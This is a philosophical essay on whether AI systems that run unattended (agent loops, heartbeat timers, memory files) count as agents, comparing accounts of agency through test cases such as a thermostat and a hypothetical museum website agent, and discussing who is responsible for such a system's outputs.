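# Agency, Intention and Responsibility in AI Systems That Run Without Further Prompts

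## Systems that keep running after a person starts them

An unattended system is a machine or program that, once a person starts it, keeps producing outputs without a human prompt for each one. Examples include clockwork toys, thermostats and programs built around large language models, which can write code, send messages and run experiments for days while nobody watches. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a modest example. Five times a day, a small computer in the developer's home starts a session of Claude Code, a coding program from the AI company Anthropic. The session works through eight of his software projects, sorting bug reports, repairing failing tests and writing features he requested the night before. Holloran reviews and accepts the changes, and the next session starts from the updated projects.

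People tend to describe such systems as they would describe a person, saying that a program "decided" to rewrite a function or "wanted" a test to pass. Whether these descriptions are literally true bears on who deserves credit for the work and who is responsible for any damage.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and computes what is likely to come next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) describes the steps for GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose basic design later models largely follow. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. "Elephants don't play" becomes five tokens. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers, then adjusts these numbers through 96 successive blocks of calculation so that they reflect the token's context. It uses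 the results to compute a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, converts the highest scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. In this example, "chess" is a likely draw and "video games" is less likely. The program adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

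The model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed while it generates text, and only the text carries over from one pass to the next. Once the model finishes a reply, it does no calculation until another program calls it again. Within a reply, though, every token after the first depends on the model's own earlier tokens, so even an ordinary chatbot uses its own output as input. The unprompted outputs at issue in an unattended system are larger units, such as whole replies, pictures or actions.

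### The agent loop, memory and the heartbeat

Engineers turn a model's single replies into a long run by surrounding the model with ordinary software. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running systems, calls this software the harness. It consists of the control loop, the tools, the memory and the procedures for recovering from errors. According to the survey, the harness often limits the length of task a system can finish more than the model does.

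The central part of these systems is the agent loop, in which a program called the harness repeatedly calls a model. On each pass, the harness assembles a text from the standing instructions, the goal, a list of available tools and a record of the model's earlier outputs and the results of its actions. If the model's continuation contains a tool request in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool, which may search the web, execute a command or send an email. It then adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Otherwise, the loop ends and the person sees a reply. Prakash (2026) observes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that most such systems share this loop, from Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

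Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before it stopped. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

A system that runs for days needs two more parts. The first is memory, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once and the record of the run soon exceeds that limit. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term working memory, which is the text the model is currently processing, from long-term memory, a store from which the harness copies relevant pieces back into that text. In OpenClaw, the store is a set of plain text files, with a running log for each day and a separate file of lasting facts and preferences. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experimental study of OpenClaw systems,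 describes how the harness prompts the model to write down what it will need later, shortly before compressing an overlong record. In those experiments, continuity between sessions was still fairly unreliable.

The second part starts the loop when nobody has written a message. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes a system at set intervals to decide what, if anything, to do next. OpenClaw's documentation page *Automation* gives a default interval of 30 minutes. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test suite for desktop systems, reproduces the text that OpenClaw's timer delivered, an instruction to read a particular file, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. The model receives this text much as it would a message from the user, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) also notes. With a heartbeat, the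 model therefore still responds to a prompt that somebody wrote, but a timer delivers it later, without a person having to be present.

The details of this arrangement keep changing. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat is now an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check". During a check, the model can rewrite the job's private notes, and it can finish without sending anything.

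*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) shows how long a system with these parts can run after one start. The system, built at Salesforce, spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked on it once a day. It woke 211 times, about once an hour, and 47 times it had to resume its work from files after losing or compressing its context. It referred 25 matters to the person. The team writes that "initiative must be manufactured," and their design does this with a clock, a checkpoint file and a list of the person's earlier answers.

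### What sets off an output

Four things can trigger an output from an unattended system: a human message; a timer, as with the heartbeat; an event in the surroundings, such as an incoming email or a failed test; or the system's own earlier output, when the end of one turn starts the next. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a mode of the last kind, in which a second model checks the user's stated condition each time the first would stop, and sends the first back to work until the condition holds or a set number of turns has passed. Anthropic's reference pages for Claude Code also list the elapsed interval and the finished turn as separate starting conditions.

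Real runs combine these triggers. Prakash's recurring example is a program that orders parts for a manufacturer. Falling stock sets it off, a manager approves the price two days later, and the goods arrive after another three weeks. The program produces short bursts of output in between. In the Salesforce system, a timer started each session after an interval that the model had written at the end of the previous one. In August 2026, Gizmodo reported on code for an unreleased mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding program, in which Codex would create follow-up tasks for itself after completing the first.

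The trigger of an output is also distinct from the source of its goal. A clock starts Holloran's sessions, but they build features he asked for.

### Four test devices

Arguments about unattended systems are easier to check against simple cases, and four devices will serve for this.

| Device | What a person does | What sets off each later output | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-up toy | Winds the spring and lets go | Its own previous movement | Steps, until the spring runs down |
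| Thermostat | Sets a temperature | An event: the room becomes too cold or warm enough | Heating on, heating off |
| Drawing program | Runs it once | Its own output: finishing one picture starts the next | New pictures, indefinitely |
| Museum agent | Writes a standing instruction and switches on a heartbeat | A timer, then its own output within each wake | Text, web pages, emails |

The toy keeps going without help and does not sense its surroundings. The thermostat responds to the room's temperature and brings it back towards a set level. The drawing program has no sensors, but it composes each picture from its programmer's rules and random numbers, so even the programmer cannot predict what the next one will look like. The museum agent is a language model in an agent loop. Every half hour, a timer sends it the same instruction to keep a small museum's website up to date and deal with enquiries.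 It has a memory file and can publish pages and send email without anyone's approval.

Because the devices differ in these ways, comparing them shows which features an argument depends on. Someone who holds that the museum agent acts because it runs by itself must either say the same of the toy or name another feature that the toy lacks.

### Two senses of "agent" and two of "autonomy"

In engineering, "agent" describes how a system works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition. Anthropic's researchers used a narrower definition for their measurements, an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, and noted that the field has no agreed definition.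 In current usage, "AI agent" mostly means a model in an agent loop with tools.

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, rather than just have things happen to you. For example, someone who jumps into a pond is acting, while someone who slips into it is not. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity requires. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents, stresses that "agent" means something rather different in philosophy than in AI, because philosophers are asking about intention and whether an agent's mental states cause what it does. Knowing that a product is an AI agent therefore doesn't show whether it has intentions or whether mental states cause its behavior.

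"Autonomy" likewise has two senses. Operational autonomy is working without human involvement for a period. Self-governance, the stronger philosophical sense, is setting or endorsing one's own goals and norms. Feng and colleagues discuss operational autonomy, which they define as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from what the system can do and where it works. In their example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

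At Feng and colleagues' first level, the user plans and directs the work, and the system helps when asked. At the second, the user and the system divide the tasks and edit a shared plan. At the third, the system makes the plan and consults the user for preferences and expertise. At the fourth, it involves the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval. At the fifth, the user can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues call the first-level user an "operator", which is narrower than the common meaning of the person or organisation that sets a system up, starts it and can stop it. Holloran, who reviews finished changes, is closest to a fourth-level user. The museum agent is below the fifth level if its operator can send it corrections, even if the operator sends none for a month.

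Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. In their example, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while a program with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. The example shows that running time and range of action vary independently. It is less useful for the philosophical question, because it implies that a program with fewer tools has less agency, whereas a prisoner has fewer options than other people and is no less an agent. Feng and colleagues say that they use "intention" broadly, for any impetus to action, and that some people deny artificial systems can form true intentions.

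Anthropic's figures fit the separation too. The company had its own model rate nearly a million tool uses on a ten-point scale of independence from human instructions. Automated health checks during heartbeats, which are very routine work, averaged 8.0, among the highest scores.

None of this shows that a system governs itself. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium where the McGill researcher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI agents lack self-governance because, although they adapt and interact, their goals come from outside. The philosopher Jeff Sebo cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing.

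### Attribution, responsibility and liability

Suppose that at three in the morning the museum agent publishes a page falsely stating that a donor's painting is a forgery. The page can be attributed to someone or something in at least three ways. Attribution as cause identifies what brought the page about, which might include the heartbeat, the standing instruction, a misleading email in the inbox or an unlucky draw of tokens. Attribution as doer identifies whoever performed the act of publishing it. Attribution as answerable identifies whoever owes the donor an explanation and a correction.

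Causation, action and answerability do not always go together. If a wind-up toy walks into a candle and starts a fire, the toy's movement is a cause, and the person who wound it up may well have to answer for the damage, yet it would be odd to say that either of them set fire to the house. In Facal's report, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel draws on P. F. Strawson, for whom ordinary life depends on people treating one another as able to explain, apologise and be held to account. When a system runs unattended, it may be unclear whom to approach. Anthropic's *Set up routines* states that anyone in a shared work channel can edit its scheduled jobs, and that these jobs keep running after their creator leaves the organisation unless someone removes the creator from the channel.

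Being answerable can mean being morally responsible, that is, a fitting target of praise or blame. It can also mean liability, a legal duty to pay for or put right a harm. A person can be liable without being to blame. For example, the law may make a careful owner pay for damage that no care would have prevented. Some writers worry about the opposite case, a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for it.

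The forged-painting page raises the question of whether the museum agent published it as a curator would have, or was only where a process started by its operator kept running. If the agent did act, there are the further questions of whether it meant to make the claims on the page and whether it could ever be blamed for them. If it did not, the operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, but the operator was asleep, had never heard of the painting, and had asked only for an up-to-date website.

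## Agency: what makes something an agent

Philosophers and engineers disagree about what a thing needs in order to have agency. Hardly anyone thinks a wind-up toy acts, but the museum agent is a harder case. Five accounts of agency lead to different conclusions about it, depending mostly on whether an agent's goals must be its own and where one draws the boundary of the system.

### The capacity for intentional action

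The standard view in analytic philosophy, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that agency is the capacity for intentional action. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) sets out Davidson's version. Behaviour is an action only if someone does it intentionally and for a reason, and the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states are beliefs and "pro attitudes", Davidson's term for desires, urges and other ways of favouring something. For example, a curator takes down a false page because she wants the website to be accurate and believes that the page is wrong.

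The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidents. Suppose the curator wants to delete a page, knows that one key will do it, and is so nervous at the thought that her hand twitches and hits the key. Her desire and belief caused the deletion, but she did not delete the page intentionally.

On this view the toy, the thermostat and the drawing program are not agents, since they have no beliefs or desires to act on. Whether the museum agent is one depends on whether it has any. Longin argues that the AI systems of 2020 did not, because any content their internal states had came from their developers, while the standard view requires states whose content comes from within the system. Until someone settles this question about intention, it remains unclear whether language models are agents on the standard view.

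Critics think the view leaves out too much. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, ask whether it can cover dolphins, bonobos and human infants, and Longin points out that people do most everyday things automatically. Some of these cases are less damaging than they look. A small child who grabs another child's toy wants the toy and believes it is within reach, which is all Davidson requires. Simple organisms are a more serious problem, because a bacterium pursues food without anything most philosophers would call a belief.

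### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition without mental states in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). As Symons and Abumusab summarise it, an agent must have three properties:

- Interactivity: it responds to stimuli from its environment.
- Autonomy: it governs its behaviour independently of those stimuli.
- Adaptability: it modifies its states, and the rules by which they change, in the light of success or failure.

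Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than self-governance. It requires only that some of the system's changes come from inside it.

The conditions apply at a chosen level of description, which Floridi calls a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer decides to consider. Someone judging a wine considers its taste, while someone ordering it considers the maker, vintage and price, and each description suits its purpose.

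The toy and the drawing program fail the first condition. An ordinary thermostat fails the other two, because it switches only when the temperature changes and its rule stays the same. The museum agent has all three properties if the observer considers the whole installation. It answers emails, its timer starts work when no email has arrived, and the notes in its memory file change how it handles the next enquiry. The language model alone has neither autonomy nor adaptability, because it does not start or change by itself.

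The definition may be too broad. A thermostat that learns a household's habits also meets it, since it senses the room, starts the heating at hours it has calculated, and revises its schedule when someone overrides it. Barandiaran and Almendros call Floridi's notion of agency too liberal on the related ground that a system can produce an output without that output being an action.

Floridi and Sanders could accept the learning thermostat as a very simple agent. But their definition would then count both the learning thermostat and the museum agent as agents, whether or not either does anything for a reason. The classification also depends on how much detail the description of the system includes. An engineer who reads the learning thermostat's code finds a fixed procedure for revising the schedule, so at that level of detail its rules never change.

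### Organisms and self-maintenance

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) model agency on living things and set three conditions for it. Individuality means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to define the boundary. Interactional asymmetry means the system is an active source of its interactions with its environment. Normativity means it regulates these interactions by norms it generates itself, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

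Each condition excludes something that the others would allow. When water passes through a cell's membrane by osmosis, the cell is an individual and may benefit, but it is not the source of the process. A kitten warmed by its mother also benefits, but the mother is the source of the warming. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease originate in that person's body but follow no norm. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds its parts and its membrane, sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without it, and it changes the rotation of its flagella to reach more.

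Being the source of an interaction turns out to be hard to define. Supplying the energy is not necessary, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight wing movements. Statistical measures of influence do not work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by what they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how each affects the other:

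d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in response to both. The third introduces an asymmetry because the system changes *p*, one of the conditions under which the two interact, during some interval *T*. The diver's leg muscles do this by pushing the diver off the rock and into the air, which starts a fall that gravity then continues.

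Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network as a whole also needs certain conditions in its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

None of the four devices meets this definition. The toy's spring and legs do not produce or repair each other. The thermostat maintains a temperature that a person chose, and it does not deteriorate when the room gets cold. The drawing program's existence does not depend on its pictures, and the museum agent's does not depend on the website.

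### Whether an agent must be alive or at risk

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the network could consist of other processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits. They do require that an agent's identity be at stake in what it does, although the threat may be only a tension or imbalance.

People who act against their own survival, such as hunger strikers, look like counterexamples because they are plainly acting, yet their actions damage the processes that keep them alive. A reply can draw on Barandiaran and Almendros's account, in which people have a psychological identity made of habits. They sustain this identity by acting, and it generates norms beyond those of biology. A hunger striker can therefore preserve an identity as a campaigner while harming their body. This reply is reasonable, but it makes it harder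 to rule out in advance that a program could have such an identity.

Danger alone would not be enough. The operator of the museum agent could decide to delete it if its running costs exceeded a budget. The program would then face something like death, but the operator would have imposed the threat, and the program's parts would still not sustain one another. The memory file stays as it is if nobody touches it, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart.

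The definition thus requires continual self-production. Barandiaran and colleagues defend this requirement mainly by appealing to how people ordinarily use words such as "action". Their table of test cases contains a gas, two kinds of cell, a person with tremors and a kitten. It doesn't include a non-living thing that pursues a goal, so it cannot show that such a thing is not an agent.

### Language models as automata

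Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that they are automata, which carry out complicated operations without human intervention but cannot define their own identity or norms. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the theory of mind one starts from. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, as the computational tradition holds, it is hard to deny that language models are agents.

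On individuality, they argue that a model does not produce itself, since people build and maintain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, because the text being processed, the network of calculations and the hardware are all candidates. On normativity, they argue that a model's standard of success comes from a training procedure that people designed, and that the model does not risk degrading if it does badly. Their verdict on asymmetry is more qualified. A prompt starts the model, but the model's own outputs then help to steer it, more so when it has memory, planning and tools. They compare the model to something rolling downhill from its prompt, and a well-built agent loop to a way for it to reshape the landscape as it rolls.

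They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. The comparison only partly supports their conclusion. The hero is clearly an agent when he has his notes, so dependence on an external memory cannot be what disqualifies the museum agent. Unlike the museum agent, he has aims of his own to write down.

Part of their evidence is also out of date. They observe that models can often identify their own mistakes when asked but never notice them unprompted. Holloran's coding sessions now repair failing tests without a human request for each repair. The argument about norms still holds, because Holloran and other people set the standards the sessions work to.

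Longin applies the same three conditions and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that an AI system has hardware or software that distinguishes it from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect them, and has a goal, such as reducing an error score. Symons and Abumusab similarly argue that a chatbot is a distinguishable party to a conversation and shapes its replies by built-in rules, such as the 23 given to DeepMind's Sparrow. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly require the system to generate its own boundary and norms, and both readings drop that requirement. They show that AI systems satisfy a weaker definition, which may suit artefacts better but needs its own defence.

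### A profile of graded capacities

Instead of looking for the point at which agency begins, some philosophers describe how much of it a system has along several dimensions. Leonard Dung has proposed a profile of this kind. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, draw up another, with seven capacities that can each vary by degree:

- Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
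- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and directing resources towards them.
- Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
- Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
- Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- Learning: revising expectations when outcomes differ from them.
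- Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust also has a low agency profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a sort, as long as one keeps their limits in mind.

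The wind-up toy scores close to zero on every dimension. The thermostat detects one feature of its environment and directs the heating toward one target, but it does not plan or learn. The drawing program makes selections without detecting anything or learning from results. Because autonomy on this list means exercising the other capacities independently, the program scores low on autonomy too, however long it runs. The museum agent keeps track of its inbox and its notes, plans a series of steps, uses tools and changes course when one fails. It is less clear whether the agent assigns expected values to its options. Its goal comes from the operator. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, and that the agents are free mainly to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

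A profile gives much more information about a system than a yes or no. But it gives no way to weigh one capacity against another, so it cannot always rank two systems. For example, a chess program may plan far better than a sponge larva but be helpless outside its game. Longin's version avoids this problem by arranging kinds of agency on a single scale, from minimal agency up to Davidson's, but it loses the information in the separate dimensions.

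### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. One could in principle test this by experiment. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change shape if someone widened the pipe.

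Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

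*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

The mouse has a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 0.30 chance if it chooses left, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. This reverses the chances, and the mouse switches to the left. It also switches if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. These switches show that the mouse chooses a direction because of where that choice leads.

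The method can also distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter breaks the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese, changes in the ice no longer affect the mouse's choice. This indicates that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The same reasoning covers the toy with its maker and the drawing program with its programmer. It also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The training process is an agent because it adapts to what works, but the learned behaviour generally is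 not an agent once it is fixed.

Whether this attributes agency to the designer or the device depends on which one adapts. With the thermostat, it is the designer, so calling the designer and thermostat together an agent adds little to calling the designer one. Reinforcement learning is more interesting because an automatic procedure adapts the system, and people may have no idea what behaviour it will settle on. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

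The museum agent is hard to classify. Its model is frozen, which counts against calling it an agent. Yet if its publishing tool began deleting pages and the model received the error reports, a capable system would probably stop using the tool. This looks like the mouse's adaptation, but one could also describe it as a single fixed rule receiving a new input.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a general problem with Kenton and colleagues' method, which relies on separating ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, without defining what makes something a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings.

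### The verdicts compared

In the table, "the museum agent" means the model together with its agent loop, memory and timer. The entries apply the accounts to the plain form of each device.

| Account | Wind-up toy | Thermostat | Drawing program | Museum agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | No | No | No | Only if it has intentions |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | No | No, but a learning thermostat passes | No | Yes |
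| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | No |
| Graded profile | Close to zero | Very low | Very low | Much higher, but with a goal from outside |
| Adaptation to changed effects | Only with its maker | Only with its designer | Only with its programmer | Yes, if changes in its notes and context count as changes in its way of acting |

Neither the toy nor the drawing program is an agent by itself under any of these accounts, though a profile may record a trace of agency in them. So running unattended is not enough to make something an agent. The accounts disagree about the museum agent because it adapts a great deal but pursues goals that people gave it.

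### Where the system ends

Several of these verdicts would change if we drew the system's boundary elsewhere. The museum agent's language model cannot follow up on its own work, but the model together with its loop and memory file can. If we also include the operator, the system certainly contains an agent, because the operator is one.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. They describe a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each possible move and an actor that uses those predictions to choose a move. They regard both a detailed model of the program, which contains two agents with different aims, and a coarser model, which contains one, as accurate. The choice still matters in practice, because an analysis that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward.

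Barandiaran and colleagues designed the individuality condition to avoid this problem. They argue that if an observer has to say where an agent begins and ends, the observer is also an agent and needs another observer to define it, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary. The regress is a good reason to think that some agents do so, but it does not show that all agents must, because an observer that draws its own boundary could also draw the boundaries of other things without any regress.

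The boundary observers draw around an agent need not be arbitrary, because the question they are asking can determine it. Someone who asks what the museum agent did overnight has to include the loop, the memory and the timer, because without them nothing would have run overnight. They also have reason to leave out the operator, who was asleep. The model's lack of memory between calls is therefore good evidence about the model but weak evidence about the museum agent, which includes the memory as well.

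### The case that current AI systems are not agents

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, which they attribute to bacteria. They begin with Floridi and Sanders's three properties and read them more strictly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

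1. A basic agent perceives and responds to its environment, acts without constant direction and learns from experience, in pursuit of objectives that it defines itself.
2. AI systems optimise objectives that their programming and training have fixed in advance, and models such as ChatGPT do not learn from experience as they run.
3. AI systems therefore only appear to be directed at goals.

The claim about learning is weaker for systems with a memory than for the chatbots that Formosa and colleagues mainly discuss. The museum agent's parameters do not change, but its notes and behaviour do. The argument therefore depends mostly on the demand for self-defined objectives, which goes beyond Floridi and Sanders's definition.

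One might object that a bacterium did not choose its objective either, since evolution gave it the tendency to survive. Formosa and colleagues can answer that survival matters to the bacterium in a way that the website does not matter to the museum agent. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, while the museum agent is unharmed if the website is years out of date. This difference shows that the museum agent has no stake in its goal, but the argument also needs the premise that nothing can act towards a goal in which it has no stake. Someone who rejects the self-maintenance account has little reason to accept that premise.

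The argument about full autonomy is stronger. It uses a spectrum that starts with machine autonomy, which a self-driving car has and a remote-controlled car lacks. Full autonomy, at the far end, requires an agent to set its own goals, to choose among an adequate range of worthwhile options, and to examine and revise its own values. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the second requirement with a man trapped in a pit, whose choices are so limited that he does not direct his own life. Harry Frankfurt contributed the idea that an autonomous person can want to have the desires they act on.

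Formosa and colleagues argue that AI systems lack these abilities. They compare the systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems do not govern themselves, but not the claim that they do not act, since people with an oppressive upbringing still act. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that future systems could be agents, and they think basic agency may not require consciousness.

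### The case for graded and social agency

Symons and Abumusab reject what they call threshold accounts, which use a single set of criteria to separate agents from everything else. They argue that such accounts handle animals and infants badly and make practical questions harder to answer. For example, after a crash on autopilot, an investigator has to separate the car's decisions from the driver's to assess the driver and the developers. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure faster than a person can notice, so the driver cannot be held responsible for each adjustment.

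Abilities also vary with the setting. A self-driving car may cope well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city. When an ambulance needs to pass, pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to mount the pavement, while pedestrians in San Francisco might be alarmed if it did. A car could therefore steer very well but have little or no social agency, which Symons and Abumusab understand as the ability to respond to social norms and intervene in social life.

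The traffic cases show that investigators need to know which component controlled what, and how well. It does not follow that each component is an agent, because an engineer can describe exactly what the anti-lock brakes did without calling them agents. A defender of a threshold account can accept all of these facts as facts about control rather than agency.

Symons and Abumusab argue more directly that people hold conversations with chatbots, and that a conversation has at least two parties. They think it begs the question to deny that these are conversations merely because only agents can converse. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the experience to imagining an absent friend's side of a conversation. In their view, the chatbot's replies do come from outside, but the person still supplies the sense that someone is there. The experience of conversing cannot show which explanation is right.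 Symons and Abumusab would agree that users' impressions do not settle the matter, because people readily attribute too much agency to machines.

Their position therefore has to rest on what chatbots do. Influence on social life is too weak a criterion, since the telephone also changed friendships and business. Responding to norms is a more promising criterion. If the donor complains about the forgery page, the museum agent can apologise, ask for documents, correct the text and adjust its tone, and each step depends on what the donor wrote. On the social account, this is a limited form of action, whether or not the museum agent cares about the donor.

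Much of the remaining disagreement is about where on the scale the word "agent" should start to apply. Formosa and colleagues also recognise degrees of machine autonomy, and Symons and Abumusab accept that chatbots differ greatly from adult humans. The choice of word matters less once someone has described what a system can do, except in practices such as blame that require a yes or no. Symons and Abumusab treat moral responsibility as something an agent either has or lacks, so the museum agent could have a rich profile and still be the wrong thing to blame for the page.

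## Intelligence: whether skill at a task implies agency

When a program writes a tactful letter or repairs a difficult bug, people often conclude that something in it must be acting. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The system produces intelligent outputs, meaning outputs that a person would need intelligence to produce.
2. Only something intelligent can produce such outputs.
3. Anything intelligent is an agent.
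4. The system is therefore an agent.

The argument from skill to agency works only if "intelligent" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means successful at reaching goals, an intelligent thing need not be an agent in the philosophical sense. If it means having thought or reason, a system might perform the task well without being intelligent.

### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into a single definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula that can in principle score any machine's intelligence.

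In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action and aims to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

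The score adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
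- *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means that one adds the weighted results together, and Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

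For example, an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1024. An agent whose expected reward there is 0.8 adds 0.8/1024 to its score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess is only one environment. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats them scores higher.

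The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. In practice, testers would also have to approximate *K*, because no program can calculate it for every environment.

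Different weights would change which systems score highest, but every version of the formula takes an agent as given. Anything that turns a history into actions counts as an agent. Legg and Hutter's examples include a person pressing keys and a program that outputs the digits of √*e*, which is not trying to achieve anything. The goal also comes from outside the agent, because the environment supplies the rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, but they include it in the environment for convenience.

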